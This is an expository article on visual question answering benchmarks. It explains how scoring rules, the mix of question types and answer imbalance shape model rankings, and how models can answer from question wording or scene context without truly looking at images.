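The designers of VQA v1 chose automatic marking before anyone wrote a question. Zitnick and colleagues argue that a good test of machine intelligence must be easy to evaluate but hard to solve, and questions with answers such as "yes", "blue" or "two" were easy to evaluate.

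Agrawal and colleagues also told the workers who answered the questions to be brief, to reply to yes/no questions with just "yes" or "no", and to write numbers as digits. Most of the answers about photographs were a single word. The ten most common were "yes", "no", "2", "1", "white", "3", "red", "blue", "4" and "green", which together made up about 51% of all the answers about photographs.

Exact matching works well for such words and badly for most others. Wu and colleagues reproduce a VQA v1 question about where the magazines in a picture are. Three of the ten people answered "on stool", three "stool", two "on bar stool", one "on table" and one "on chair". "On bar stool" may well be the most precise answer, but it scores only 0.67 by the basic formula, and "on the seat" would score zero. Across the dataset, people who could see the photographs scored 96% on "is there" questions and 86%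 on both "how many" and "what color", but only 44% on "where". That gap comes partly from real disagreement and partly from differences in wording.

The scoring rule can't have directly influenced the people who wrote the VQA v1 questions, because their instructions didn't mention scoring. It had more influence on later researchers who chose which questions to keep. In *Yin and Yang*, Zhang, Goyal and colleagues (2015) used only yes/no questions, partly because these are easier to evaluate than open-ended ones and partly because a question like "Is the man playing tennis?" already names everything a model has to check. When Kafle and Kanan imported questions into TDIUC, they took only those with one-word answers from Visual Genome. From VQA v1, they took questions with answers of one or two words, provided that at least five of the ten annotators agreed. Filters like these favour questions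 about colours, counts and object names over questions that ask for explanations or descriptions.

### The case for checkable questions

There is a good argument for asking questions with definite answers. Hudson and Manning present it as an advantage that GQA's questions are objective, unambiguous and answerable from the image alone, and they compare them with VQA questions about the same pictures, such as "Does this man need a haircut?" and "Is the player safe?" Sensible people could disagree about either, so a wrong answer would be weak evidence about a model's visual ability. "What color is the clock?" usually has a definite answer, so a model that gets it wrong has made a mistake.

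That is true, but generated questions are less clear-cut than the defence implies. *'Just because you are right, doesn't mean I am wrong'* (2021) reports six kinds of problem found in a manual check of 600 GQA questions. Some questions had several reasonable answers, of which GQA accepts only one. Others referred to an object with a description that fitted more than one thing in the picture, and in some cases the scene graph was wrong. The paper reports detecting ambiguous references in only about 2.9% of the questions in both the balanced training set and the balanced validation set.

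The defence is a good reason to leave out questions about haircuts, and probably most "why" questions, but not questions about distance or what objects are for, because many of those have definite answers. "Which is closer to the camera, the bicycle or the car?" is as objective as any question about left and right. Kafle and Kanan wanted questions such as "What object can be used to break glass?" in TDIUC, but found that templates could not readily produce them, so they trained twelve volunteers to write them by hand, along with questions about people's feelings. TDIUC ended up with 521 questions about what objects are for, compared with 164,762 counting questions and 657,134 questions about whether an object is present.

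## How does the mix of question types change a model's score?

The larger a question type's share of a benchmark, the more it affects a model's overall score, so changing the mix can change which of two models scores higher. TDIUC, a dataset with 12 question types, is the best example because its paper reports every model's score under several ways of averaging.

### Three ways to average

Suppose a benchmark has k question types. Call the number of questions of each type n₁, n₂, … nₖ, the model's accuracy on each type a₁, a₂, … aₖ, and the total number of questions N. Simple accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly:

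simple accuracy = (n₁a₁ + n₂a₂ + … + nₖaₖ) / N

A model's overall score is the average of its accuracies on the separate question types, weighted by each type's share of the questions. These weights depend on how many questions of each type the dataset's makers happened to collect, and usually nobody chose them.

The larger a question type's share of a dataset, the more an improvement on it raises the total score. Ten extra points on "how many" questions, which make up 10.28% of VQA v1, add about one point to the total. Ten extra points on spatial questions add 0.8 points on VQA v2 and 2.2 on GQA. Getting better at counting adds nothing directly on GQA, which has no counting type. Kafle and Kanan note that on VQA v1, a 15-point improvement on questions that start with "is" or "are" would raise the total by more than 5 points, while answering every "why" and "where" question correctly would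 raise it by only 4.1.

They proposed two alternatives that ignore the number of questions:

arithmetic mean-per-type accuracy = (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₖ) / k

harmonic mean-per-type accuracy = k / (1/a₁ + 1/a₂ + … + 1/aₖ)

The arithmetic mean of a model's per-type scores gives every question type the same weight. The harmonic mean does too, but it falls below the arithmetic mean when scores differ between types. A model that scores 90% on one type and 10% on another has an arithmetic mean of 50% and a harmonic mean of 18%, and a model that scores zero on any type has a harmonic mean of zero.

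In TDIUC, position questions make up 2.3% of the set and object-presence questions ("Is there a cat in the image?") make up 39.7%. A ten-point gain therefore adds 0.23 points to simple accuracy if it is on position questions and about 4.0 if it is on object presence. Either gain adds 0.83 points to the arithmetic mean over the 12 types. A developer who wants a higher simple accuracy has more reason to work on object presence, where the same improvement raises the score about 17 times as much.

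### Two networks that change places

Kafle and Kanan trained several networks on TDIUC and scored them in all of these ways. The two that matter most here are a plain multi-layer perceptron (MLP) and MCB. The MLP joins a summary of the image and a summary of the question end to end and passes them through four layers. MCB combines them in a more elaborate way that lets every image feature interact with every question feature. A version of MCB with spatial attention, which gives more weight to the relevant part of the picture, won the main visual question answering contest in 2016. The table shows the version without attention.

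| Question type | Questions | Share | MLP | MCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object presence | 657,134 | 39.7% | 92.33 | 91.84 |
| Absurd | 366,654 | 22.2% | 95.96 | 83.44 |
| Colour | 195,564 | 11.8% | 53.64 | 56.93 |
| Counting | 164,762 | 10.0% | 51.12 | 50.29 |
| Subordinate object recognition | 93,555 | 5.7% | 80.55 | 84.63 |
| Scene | 66,706 | 4.0% | 91.45 | 92.04 |
| Position | 38,326 | 2.3% | 21.87 | 33.34 |
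| Sport | 31,644 | 1.9% | 90.24 | 92.47 |
| Other attributes | 28,676 | 1.7% | 41.79 | 53.24 |
| Activity | 8,530 | 0.5% | 39.22 | 51.42 |
| Sentiment | 2,095 | 0.1% | 58.33 | 65.46 |
| Use or affordance | 521 | 0.03% | 13.45 | 33.92 |
| **Simple accuracy** | 1,654,167 | 100% | 81.07 | 79.20 |
| **Arithmetic mean per type** | | | 60.87 | 65.75 |
| **Harmonic mean per type** | | | 42.80 | 58.03 |

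The MLP has higher simple accuracy than MCB, even though MCB does better on nine of the twelve question types. Most of MCB's advantage is in position, other attributes, activity, sentiment and use, which together make up less than 5% of the questions. MCB's lead on these five types adds more than 5 points to its arithmetic mean, but only about half a point to its simple accuracy.

Kafle and Kanan attribute the MLP's high score to its results on large categories such as "absurd" and object presence. Those categories do explain the high score, but the MLP's lead over MCB comes almost entirely from the absurd questions. If we multiply the difference in accuracy on each question type by that type's share of the questions, the MLP gains 2.8 points from absurd questions, 0.2 from object presence and 0.1 from counting, and loses 1.2 on everything else. Without the absurd questions, MCB would lead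 on simple accuracy too, by about 78% to 77%.

An absurd question is a genuine question from elsewhere in the dataset, attached to a picture that doesn't contain the object it asks about. The correct answer is "does not apply". Each picture received three of them, so many wordings appear more often as absurd questions than as real ones, and a network can do well just by answering "does not apply" whenever it meets such a wording. A blind baseline scored 96.71% on the absurd questions, but only 6.77% on the same questions when they did apply to the picture. MCB scored 62.44% on those genuine versions. (Guessing from the wording of a question is a larger problem than this one type, and the next section deals with it.)

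A network that answers "does not apply" too readily gains marks on the absurd questions, which make up 22% of the dataset, and loses them mostly on types with few questions. The MLP's poor results on activity, position and use fit this pattern. Kafle and Kanan also retrained a simpler linear model without absurd questions, and its accuracy on activity questions rose from 24.16% to 48.55%. So the mix of questions affects what a network learns as well as how its answers combine into a score, at least when it trains on the same dataset it is tested on.

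The reversal is therefore real, but it depends heavily on a question type that VQA and GQA don't have, so it doesn't show that rankings on those datasets would flip in the same way. The same arithmetic still applies, because both datasets have large and small question types, and a model's weakness on a small type barely affects its total score.

*Accuracy vs. Complexity* (Farazi, Khan and Barnes, 2020) compared eight ways of combining image and question features and found a weaker version of the same pattern. Its plain network, which simply joins the two sets of features, reached 84.0% simple accuracy on TDIUC, against 81.9% for MCB. The two tied on the arithmetic mean at 67.9%, and MCB scored higher on the harmonic mean, at 60.5% against 57.4%. The plain network was again better on absurd questions and worse on questions about position and use. The MCB scores are almost identical to those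 Kafle and Kanan had published for the version with attention, so the paper probably compared a new network with their old result rather than repeating the test independently.

### Common and rare answers

Giving each question type equal weight does not correct for answers that are unevenly distributed within a type. More than 35% of TDIUC's counting questions have the answer "two", so a model can score 36.19% on counting questions without counting, by always giving the most common answer.

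Kafle and Kanan correct for this with normalised accuracy. Within each question type, they calculate accuracy separately for each correct answer, with one figure for questions whose answer is "one", another for "two", and so on. They average these figures to get the type's normalised accuracy. Counting has 16 possible answers, so a model that always answers "two" gets 100% on one of them and zero on the other 15, for a normalised accuracy of 6.25%. They then average over the types to get a normalised mean-per-type accuracy.

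The correction changes some scores drastically. These are the results for MCB with attention:

| Question type | Accuracy | Normalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Object presence | 93.64 | 93.64 |
| Scene | 93.06 | 38.53 |
| Sport | 92.77 | 75.38 |
| Subordinate object recognition | 85.54 | 23.22 |
| Counting | 51.01 | 20.80 |

Subordinate object recognition questions ask for the particular kind of thing in a category, as in "What kind of furniture is in the picture?" They have 385 possible answers, but the 25 most common cover more than 80% of the questions. A model that recognised only those 25, but did so perfectly, would score over 80% before normalising and about 6.5% afterwards. The network's fall from 85.54% to 23.22% means that it was good at a few common objects and poor at most of the others. The score for object presence doesn't change because the answers to those questions are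 split evenly between "yes" and "no".

Kafle and Kanan tested whether rare answers are simply harder to learn. They trained a second copy of MCB on only the questions whose answers appeared fewer than 1,000 times in the dataset. On held-out questions of the same kind, this copy scored 84.34% on colour and 29.83% on counting, compared with 6.83% and 4.87% for the copy trained on everything. They concluded that the network can learn rare answers but tends to predict common ones because these raise its overall accuracy. However, part of the improvement must come from the second copy never having seen the common answers, so it could not wrongly predict them. Colour is an extreme case, since few of the 16 colours in TDIUC are rare enough to qualify, which leaves very few possible answers.

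Normalised accuracy is also hard to interpret for position questions, because it gives equal weight to each of their 1,300 different answers, however few questions each one has. MCB with attention scores 10.76% on position by this measure, which reflects its limited vocabulary for naming objects as well as any difficulty telling left from right.

### Vision-language models on TDIUC

The networks in these experiments are old, and all were trained on TDIUC's own training questions. In *Revisiting Multi-Modal LLM Evaluation* (2025), Lu, Srivastava and colleagues tested twelve vision-language models from 2023 and 2024 on a sample of about 27,000 TDIUC test questions, without first training them on the dataset. The researchers asked for one-word answers, accepted synonyms, and told the models to say that a question didn't apply if it was unanswerable or unrelated to the image.

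The table compares three of these models with two networks trained on TDIUC: MCB with attention and MuRel (2019). MuRel is the best earlier system that Lu and colleagues list.

| Question type | MCB with attention | MuRel | GPT-4o | LLaVA-OneVision | Mini-Gemini-HD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object presence | 93.64 | 95.75 | 77.81 | 61.94 | 92.40 |
| Absurd | 84.82 | 99.80 | 99.45 | 72.29 | 77.99 |
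| Colour | 68.54 | 74.43 | 78.97 | 82.55 | 81.95 |
| Counting | 51.01 | 61.78 | 56.14 | 62.68 | 55.95 |
| Object recognition | 85.54 | 89.41 | 69.30 | 90.74 | 76.86 |
| Scene | 93.06 | 96.11 | 67.67 | 79.93 | 82.11 |
| Position | 35.40 | 41.19 | 37.46 | 53.91 | 44.30 |
| Sport | 92.77 | 96.20 | 81.27 | 89.64 | 89.44 |
| Other attributes | 56.72 | 58.19 | 73.20 | 80.39 | 77.34 |
| Activity | 52.35 | 63.83 | 62.50 | 68.00 | 70.50 |
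| Sentiment | 66.25 | 60.65 | 28.00 | 63.00 | 77.00 |
| Use or affordance | 35.09 | 21.43 | 73.68 | 73.68 | 72.51 |
| **Simple accuracy** | 81.86 | not given | 78.30 | 69.75 | 81.43 |
| **Arithmetic mean per type** | 67.90 | 71.56 | 67.12 | 73.23 | 74.86 |

Models still do poorly on position questions. Only three of the twelve beat MuRel's 41.19%, and ten scored below 42%. Counting has also improved little. Only LLaVA-OneVision scored higher than MuRel on counting questions, and its training data included the counting dataset TallyQA.

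Scores on questions about what objects are for rose from about a third to about three-quarters, and ten of the twelve models score above 64%. The most likely explanation is that the older networks had only about 350 training questions to learn this from, while a language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about everyday objects. Scores on questions about colour and other attributes have also improved.

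Some question types that used to be easy have become harder, probably more because of the test than because of the models' visual ability. LLaVA-OneVision scores only 61.94% on object presence, where always answering "yes" would score about 50%, while three other models from the LLaVA family score above 90%. One possible cause is the instruction to say when a question doesn't apply. If there is no truck in the picture, a model might reasonably answer that "Is there a truck?" doesn't apply, and be marked wrong for not saying "no".

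The same reversal occurs between GPT-4o and LLaVA-OneVision, but with larger gaps. GPT-4o scores 8.6 points higher on simple accuracy but 6.1 points lower on the arithmetic mean across question types. It does better on the two largest types, object presence and absurd, ties on use, and does worse on the other nine. LLaVA-OneVision scores more than 11 points below the plain MLP from 2017 on simple accuracy, but 12 points above it on the arithmetic mean.

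Nearly half of LLaVA-OneVision's lead on the arithmetic mean comes from sentiment questions ("How is she feeling?"), which make up about a thousandth of the dataset. Without them, it still leads by 3.5 points. GPT-4o scored 28% on the sentiment questions, against 62.5% for its predecessor, GPT-4V. Word choice is a more likely explanation for such a large drop than a decline in the ability to read faces.

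Lu and colleagues made similar comparisons on other datasets. On the complex questions in TallyQA, such as "How many giraffes are sitting down?", GPT-4o scored 71.7% overall. When they grouped the questions by correct answer (0, 1, 2, 3, and 4 or more) and gave each group equal weight, the score fell to 56.9%. The correct answer is zero or one for more than 70% of these questions, so the overall score mostly reflects accuracy on those.

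Weighting question types equally can also raise a score, so mean-per-type accuracy is a different measure from simple accuracy, not a stricter one. On DVQA, a dataset of questions about bar charts, GPT-4o scored 64.84% overall and 73.77% when the three question types counted equally. The second score is higher because GPT-4o did best on the smallest type, questions about the structure of the chart, and worst on the type that makes up over half the dataset.

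These scores show that the choice of average can reverse a ranking. All of the models are at least two years old, so their scores are not a guide to what current models can do.

### Are equal weights any better?

An obvious objection is that equal weights are arbitrary too. In TDIUC's arithmetic mean, one question about an object's use has the same weight as roughly 1,260 questions about object presence, and no theory of vision justifies that ratio.

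When types are weighted equally, a skill's share of the score also depends on how the designer divides the types. Position is one of twelve types in TDIUC, so its weight is 8.3%. If Kafle and Kanan had split it into "left" and "right", position would have had two-thirteenths of the weight, or 15.4%, with no new questions. Their list already has some overlap of this sort. Colour is separate from other attributes, and both object presence and absurd questions depend on noticing that something is missing.

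Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, point out that benchmark designers usually choose task weights arbitrarily, and that adding many near-copies of a task unfairly helps the models that are good at it. They propose measuring how similar the tasks are and making similar ones share their weight. If two of three tasks were almost identical, those two would get about a quarter of the weight each and the third would get half. Adding another near-copy would then hardly affect the weight of very different tasks, which removes the incentive to split question types. However, the method takes the similarity measure as given, so somebody still has to decide how similar colour is to shape. That choice is also arbitrary, but it may be easier to argue about than the weights themselves.

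Simple accuracy is defensible when the questions are a fair sample of what people will ask, because it then estimates how often they will get a correct answer. Reweighting would spoil that estimate. But neither VQA v1 nor TDIUC has such a sample, because the VQA v1 workers were trying to stump an imaginary robot, and a program generated 78% of TDIUC's questions from image labels.

Question types with few questions have noisy scores, and weighting all types equally passes that noise on to the average. TDIUC has only 171 test questions about use. The MLP got 23 of them right and MCB got 58. That difference of 35 answers, out of more than half a million test questions, accounts for 1.7 of the 4.9 points between the two networks' arithmetic means. The harmonic mean is even more sensitive. If the MLP had matched MCB on these questions alone, its harmonic mean would have risen from 42.8% to about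 50.9%.

Sampling error alone can't explain MCB's lead over the MLP. The standard error of MCB's score on questions about use is about 3.6 points, which adds only 0.3 points of uncertainty to an average over 12 question types. Another of Kafle and Kanan's reversals is much less certain. RAU, a network that works through a question in several steps, beat MCB with attention by 84.26% to 81.86% on simple accuracy but lost by 67.81% to 67.90% on the arithmetic mean across types. MCB with attention would have lost that lead if it had answered two fewer questions about use correctly.

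Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2025), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, give the general formula. If the errors on different tasks are independent, the variance of a weighted average is

w₁²V₁ + w₂²V₂ + … + wₖ²Vₖ

where w is the weight of each task and V is the variance of the model's score on it. A small task has a large V. Simple accuracy gives it a tiny weight, which keeps the noise down, while equal weighting doesn't.

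In a worked example, Longjohn and colleagues compare two models on three tests with 200, 10,000 and 20,000 questions. Model B is truly 2.5 points better on the smallest test and equal on the others. It gets 115 of the 200 questions right and model A gets 100, yet the 95% confidence interval for the difference between their equally weighted averages includes zero. Longjohn and colleagues recover the correct conclusion with a Bayesian model that pulls noisy scores towards prior expectations. But the expectations they chose already had model B ahead, so the example mainly shows how much a good guess helps. Collecting more questions of the rare types would be more convincing.

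They also show how to check whether a ranking depends on the weights. They took 16 models from VTAB, a set of 19 image classification tasks in three groups, and worked out which model wins under every possible weighting of the groups, naming no winner where the top two were too close to separate. A model called Rotation is sixth on the ordinary average, with 60.4% against 68.0% for the leader. But it comes first when most of the weight is on the "structured" group, which includes tasks such as judging an object's orientation or depth. Someone choosing a model for spatial work from the overall ranking alone would have missed the best candidate.

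Weighting the question types differently does not always change how models rank. On *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra scores 65.6% when every question counts equally, 64.9% when the seven broad categories do, and 67.2% when the 21 narrower abilities do. GPT-5.6-Sol scores 37.2%, 35.1% and 36.5%, so Astra is far ahead on all three averages. Scores for single abilities call for more caution because some are based on only ten questions, so one more correct answer adds ten points.

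## Can models answer these questions without looking closely at the image?

Models can often answer these questions without looking closely at the image. A network that receives no image can score about 50% on VQA v1 and 41% on GQA. VQA v2 and GQA made guessing harder but didn't eliminate it. Models that do receive the image can still infer what that kind of scene probably contains without checking for the object in question.

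### Why some questions are easy to guess

The best a blind model can do is give the most common answer to each wording of a question. If p(a | q) is the share of questions worded q that have the answer a, then, leaving partial credit aside,

highest blind score = average over all questions of the largest p(a | q)

Guessing scores well on question types with few likely answers. Goyal and colleagues found that answering "yes" to every VQA v1 question that starts with "Do you see a" scores 87%. Even a question with many possible answers can be easy to guess if one answer is especially common. There are dozens of sports, but "tennis" is the correct answer to 41% of the questions that start with "What sport is".

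To solve this, the answers have to vary within each question wording, because making them equally common across the whole dataset isn't enough. If half of the questions are "Is there a clock?" and the answer is always "yes", while the other half are "Is the woman flying?" and the answer is always "no", the two answers are balanced, but a model that never sees the image can still score 100%.

### Scores with and without the image

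Agrawal and colleagues trained a simple network on VQA v1 twice, once with the questions alone and once with the images as well:

| Opening words | Question only | Question and image | People with the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sport | 37.96 | 81.12 | 95.59 |
| What animal | 23.12 | 59.70 | 92.51 |
| What color | 33.37 | 43.53 | 86.06 |
| Where | 16.21 | 23.49 | 43.56 |
| How many | 43.78 | 40.33 | 86.32 |
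| Is the | 70.76 | 69.87 | 95.67 |
| Is there | 86.50 | 86.37 | 96.43 |

Adding the image more than doubled the network's score on questions about sports and animals but did not improve it on "how many" and "is there" questions. One reason is that the network received only a summary of the whole picture, which is enough to tell tennis from skiing but not to count zebras. A network better at processing images would have gained more from them. Still, any model that scores around 40% on VQA v1's "how many" questions may not be counting.

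People are worse than the 2015 network at answering without the image. When Agrawal and colleagues asked workers to do this, the workers scored 40.8% overall and 30.5% on "how many" questions. The workers surely knew more about the world than the network did, so its advantage probably came from its training questions, which showed it how often the answer in this dataset is "2".

Hudson and Manning did the same comparison for GQA. Their blind baseline was an LSTM, a network that reads the question word by word, and their best model with access to the image was a network called MAC:

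| GQA question type | Blind LSTM | MAC | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence of objects | 74.33 | 81.49 | 88.1 |
| Attributes | 48.28 | 59.82 | 90.7 |
| Relations | 33.24 | 46.16 | 89.2 |
| Whole scene | 27.22 | 60.82 | 92.3 |
| Category | 22.33 | 44.38 | 90.3 |
| **All questions** | 41.07 | 54.06 | 89.3 |

Existence questions are again the easiest to guess, and the image adds only seven points to the score. The blind network also scored much higher on questions with two possible answers (61.9%) than on open ones (22.7%).

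### The paired pictures of VQA v2

VQA v2 attacks guessing with paired pictures, which Goyal and colleagues made in three steps:

1. A recognition network turned every picture into a list of numbers, and a program found the 24 pictures whose numbers were closest to those of the original.
2. A worker saw these 24 pictures with the question and its original answer, and picked one for which the question still made sense but the answer was different. For "What is the woman doing?", the new picture had to contain a woman.
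3. Ten other workers answered the question for the new picture, and their most common answer became the reference.

About 135,000 questions (22%) were left without a second picture. Often the object the question asked about was so small that the similar pictures didn't contain it. In other cases the different answer was too rare, as with "What color is the banana?", where the worker needed a picture of a banana that wasn't yellow. Guessing works particularly well on questions like that one, so the method tends to miss some of the questions where a second picture would help most.

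In about 9% of cases, the ten new workers still settled on the original answer. Hudson and Manning put the share of questions the method doesn't cover at 29%, which is about the sum of the two problems.

Goyal and colleagues then tested models trained on VQA v1 on both editions. The accuracy of the contest-winning version of MCB fell from 60.4% on the first edition to 54.2% on the second, and that of the blind baseline fell by a similar amount, from 48.2% to 41.4%. MCB's losses were mostly on yes/no questions, where its accuracy fell from 81.2% to 70.4%, compared with a fall from 34.8% to 31.6% on number questions. Part of MCB's fall might be due to the new pictures being hard to tell apart from the very similar old ones, but this can't explain the blind baseline's fall, since that model doesn't use images.

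Training on the new pairs raised MCB's accuracy to 56.1% with the same amount of training data as before, and to 59.1% with the full set, which is about twice as large. The pairs also allow a stricter test, in which a model has to answer correctly for both pictures. Another network, HieCoAtt, did so for 13.5% of the pairs after training on VQA v1 and 17.7% after training on balanced data. It still gave the same answer to both pictures in 49.4% of the pairs.

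A blind network trained on VQA v2 scores 44.3% overall, 67.0% on yes/no questions and 31.6% on number questions. The unpaired questions explain some of this, and the lenient scoring rule probably explains some more, since "yes" and "no" can both earn full or nearly full marks when the annotators disagree. With the image, MCB reached only 38.3% on number questions, less than seven points above the blind network.

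The answers to open questions also remain unbalanced. "Baseball" has overtaken "tennis" as the most common answer to "What sport", and less common sports have a larger share than before, but a few answers still dominate. Hudson and Manning considered this a serious weakness and designed GQA to deal with open questions as well.

### How GQA evens out its answers

Hudson and Manning's program could generate far more questions than they needed, so they could throw away many of those with overly common answers. Each question gets two labels from its program. "What color is the apple?" has the broad label "color" and the narrow label "apple-color". The smoothing runs first on the broad groups and then on the narrow ones:

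1. Count the answers in the group and rank them from most to least common.
2. Treat the most common answer as the "head" and all the others as the "tail", and discard head questions at random until the head is no more than a fixed multiple of the tail.
3. Move the next answer into the head and repeat, down the whole list.
4. Throughout, keep the ratio between neighbouring answers within set limits, so that the ranking doesn't change.

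Suppose 80 of 100 questions about apple colours have the answer "red", and the head (here, "red") may be at most twice the size of the tail (all other answers). The first pass discards 40 of the "red" questions, so always answering "red" would score 67% instead of 80%. Later passes adjust the balance further.

Hudson and Manning deliberately kept red as the most common colour because they wanted to preserve real-world tendencies while making them less useful for guessing. The entropy of the answers, a measure of how evenly they are spread, rose by 72%.

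The smoothing works well against always guessing the most common answer for the narrow label, which scores 54.0% on existence questions, barely above chance. But the blind LSTM scores 74.3% on the same questions, presumably because it picks up cues in the wording that the labels don't capture. Hudson and Manning also found that MAC was more accurate on questions with more words, and they suggest that long questions may reveal more. For example, a model can infer from "Is there a fence near the animal behind the man?" that the scene contains a man and an animal, and that it is probably outdoors.

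### What happens with rare answers

Smoothing leaves some answers much rarer than others, and overall accuracy can hide poor results on them. Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues (2020), in *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?*, built GQA-OOD (out of distribution) to measure accuracy on rare answers separately. They took GQA's balanced questions, kept the narrow groups whose answers were still uneven, and split each group into questions with common answers and questions with rare ones. An answer counts as rare if it comes up at most 1.2 times as often as the average answer in its group. For a question about the colour of a rose, "red" would be a common answer and "blue" a rare one.

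| Model | Common answers | Rare answers |
|---|---|---|
| Blind LSTM | 34.8 | 24.0 |
| BUTD | 49.1 | 42.1 |
| MCAN | 53.4 | 46.5 |
| LXMERT | 57.7 | 49.8 |

All the models do worse on rare answers, and the blind model loses the largest share of its score. The 1.2 threshold is lenient because it includes answers of average frequency. When Kervadec and colleagues tightened it to leave only the rarest answers, accuracy fell to about 30 points below the overall score. LXMERT, the best of these models, gave a common answer to 25% of questions with rare answers under the lenient threshold, and to 42% under a strict one.

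They also trained a network on GQA's own list of the objects in each picture instead of the picture itself. Its accuracy hardly depended on how rare the answer was. This suggests that the other networks guess the usual answer mainly when they fail to recognise something, so better vision should reduce the guessing.

Overall accuracy can hide most of the effect of unbalanced training questions. Kervadec and colleagues trained one copy of BUTD on GQA's smoothed questions and another on the raw, unbalanced ones. The two copies scored 60.7% and 59.8% on the ordinary GQA test, a gap of 0.9 points, but 24.6% and 18.3% on questions with the rarest answers, a gap of 6.3 points.

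Training methods that discourage guessing did not help either. Researchers had developed them on VQA-CP, a rearrangement of VQA in which the common answers differ between the training and test questions. One such method, LM, raised BUTD's score on the second version of VQA-CP from 40.1% to 52.0%, but lowered its score on GQA-OOD questions with rare answers from 42.1% to 32.2%. Kervadec and colleagues point out that some of these methods exploited knowledge of how VQA-CP had been rearranged, and that many researchers tuned their settings on the test questions because there was no separate set for tuning.

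### Vision-language models without the picture

Today's models are trained on far more text than these networks were, so they have more to guess from. *DatBench* (2026), by DatologyAI, reports that models can answer over 70% of VQA v2's questions without the image. In one of its examples, a model answered "white" to "What color is the toilet?" because most toilets are white.

The 70% figure is best read as an upper limit on what guessing can reach, not as the score a blind model would get. The team put the questions to 27 models, and for datasets with open-ended answers it counted a question as answerable if even one model got it right. If 27 models guessed independently on a yes/no question, at least one would almost certainly be right. Real models tend to make the same guesses, so the effect is smaller than that.

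*MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) applied a more cautious rule to 18 newer benchmarks. Five models were given only the text of each question, eight times, and the question was discarded if their average accuracy was above 50%, or above 80% for yes/no questions. This removed 40.7% of the 23,250 questions. Without the images, the models averaged 66.7% on AI2D (questions about school science diagrams) and 51.2% on MMMU (university-level exam questions). Many of those questions test knowledge that a model trained on enough text already has.

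After further filters removed questions that were too easy or faulty, the average score of 27 models fell by 20.3%, but their ranking hardly changed (the rank correlation was 0.98). So guessable and very easy questions seem to inflate scores more than they reorder models. But this correlation is a poor check on whether guessing affects the comparison of two similar models. The 27 models range from very small to very large, and *DatBench* points out that even a random selection of questions will usually put such a group in the right order.

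Some recent tests are much harder to answer by guessing. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six open models score between 1% and 9% without the image. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) gave GPT-6-Astra 522 tasks three times each, with the pictures and other media removed. The model passed 67 tasks at least once but only 4 on all three attempts, as we would expect from lucky guesses.

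GPT-6-Astra's explanations for its guesses could be quite convincing. When asked whether a seated musician could reach out and touch the orchestra's director, it correctly answered, without seeing the picture, that he couldn't, because the director was too far away. A plausible description of a scene is therefore not good evidence that a model has looked at the image.

### Judging by the scene

A blind baseline can only detect guesses based on the question. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) looked for guesses based on the rest of the picture. They mainly used 300 questions from POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions about whether an object is present. About half of the correct answers are "yes", and most of the seven models tested scored 50% when given a plain black picture, so models could gain little from the wording alone.

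In the first test, discarding 75% of the visual tokens at random lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B by only about 3%. This is less dramatic than it sounds, because the image encoder has already mixed information from different parts of the picture by that stage, and the remaining tokens may still carry traces of the missing ones. Blacking out three-quarters of the picture itself lowered accuracy more. Qwen3-VL-32B fell from 96% to 81%, and the other models ended up between 76% and 80%.

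The more telling experiments changed only the object in question. Lan and colleagues took questions whose correct answer was "yes" and edited the pictures in three ways. They blacked out the object's own pixels, blacked out the whole rectangle around it, or had an image generator replace it with something else. The table shows how often each model still said "yes":

| Model | Original | Object masked | Rectangle masked | Object swapped |
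|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 90% | 74% | 35% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99% | 94% | 84% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93% | 75% | 44% | 27% |
| InternVL3-8B | 97% | 80% | 57% | 37% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96% | 83% | 59% | 50% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97% | 87% | 71% | 63% |

Masking an object's exact pixels leaves a black silhouette, which may help explain the 90% for Qwen3-VL-32B. A person who saw a giraffe-shaped silhouette in a picture of the savannah would probably also say there was a giraffe. Covering the object with a rectangle hides the outline and lowers the "yes" rate for every model.

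The swapped pictures are better evidence. In each one, something else has plainly replaced the object, so the correct answer is "no", but the models answered "yes" between 27% and 63% of the time. Each rate is based on 117 pictures and has a standard error of four or five percentage points, so sampling error can't explain rates this high.

The models do respond to the edits. Lan and colleagues measured how much more likely a model was to answer "yes" than "no", and this margin shrank after every edit, though it often stayed positive. The size of the effect depends on the benchmark. On MME, another collection of mostly yes/no questions, masking the rectangle cut Qwen3-VL-32B's "yes" rate from 83% to 28%.

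Lan and colleagues tested POPE, A-OKVQA, MME and AMBER, but neither VQA nor GQA. Their results still bear on existence questions in general, because "Is there a baseball glove?" is the same task in any dataset. A correct "yes" may only show that the model recognised a baseball field. In VQA v1 and GQA the wording helps as well, so a high score on their existence questions is weaker evidence of sight than the same score on POPE. A correct "no" can have the same weakness if the object would be out of place in the scene, since a model can rule out a giraffe in a kitchen without searching for one. (Counting has a similar problem with altered pictures, which the next section describes.)

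### Is guessing a part of seeing?

There is arguably nothing wrong with answering this way. People use context too, and will take a grey blur next to a keyboard for a computer mouse. Hudson and Manning themselves call an educated guess "a legitimate choice" when there is nothing better to go on. They objected to VQA-CP partly because it may unfairly penalise models for learning what is usually true.

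Probability theory supports relying heavily on context when an object is hard to see, but only slightly when it is in plain view. Suppose that nine out of ten pictures of a certain kind of scene contain a baseball glove. If a black rectangle covers the place where the glove would be, the picture adds no information, and a viewer should still put the chance of a glove at 90%. Now suppose the spot is clearly visible and contains a teapot, and that such a view is 100 times as likely when there is no glove as when there is one. The odds of a glove then fall from 9:1 to 9:100, which is a chance of about 8%.

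By this standard, the "yes" answers to masked pictures are mostly defensible, but the "yes" answers to swapped pictures are mistakes. Answering "red" when the picture clearly shows a blue rose is also a mistake.

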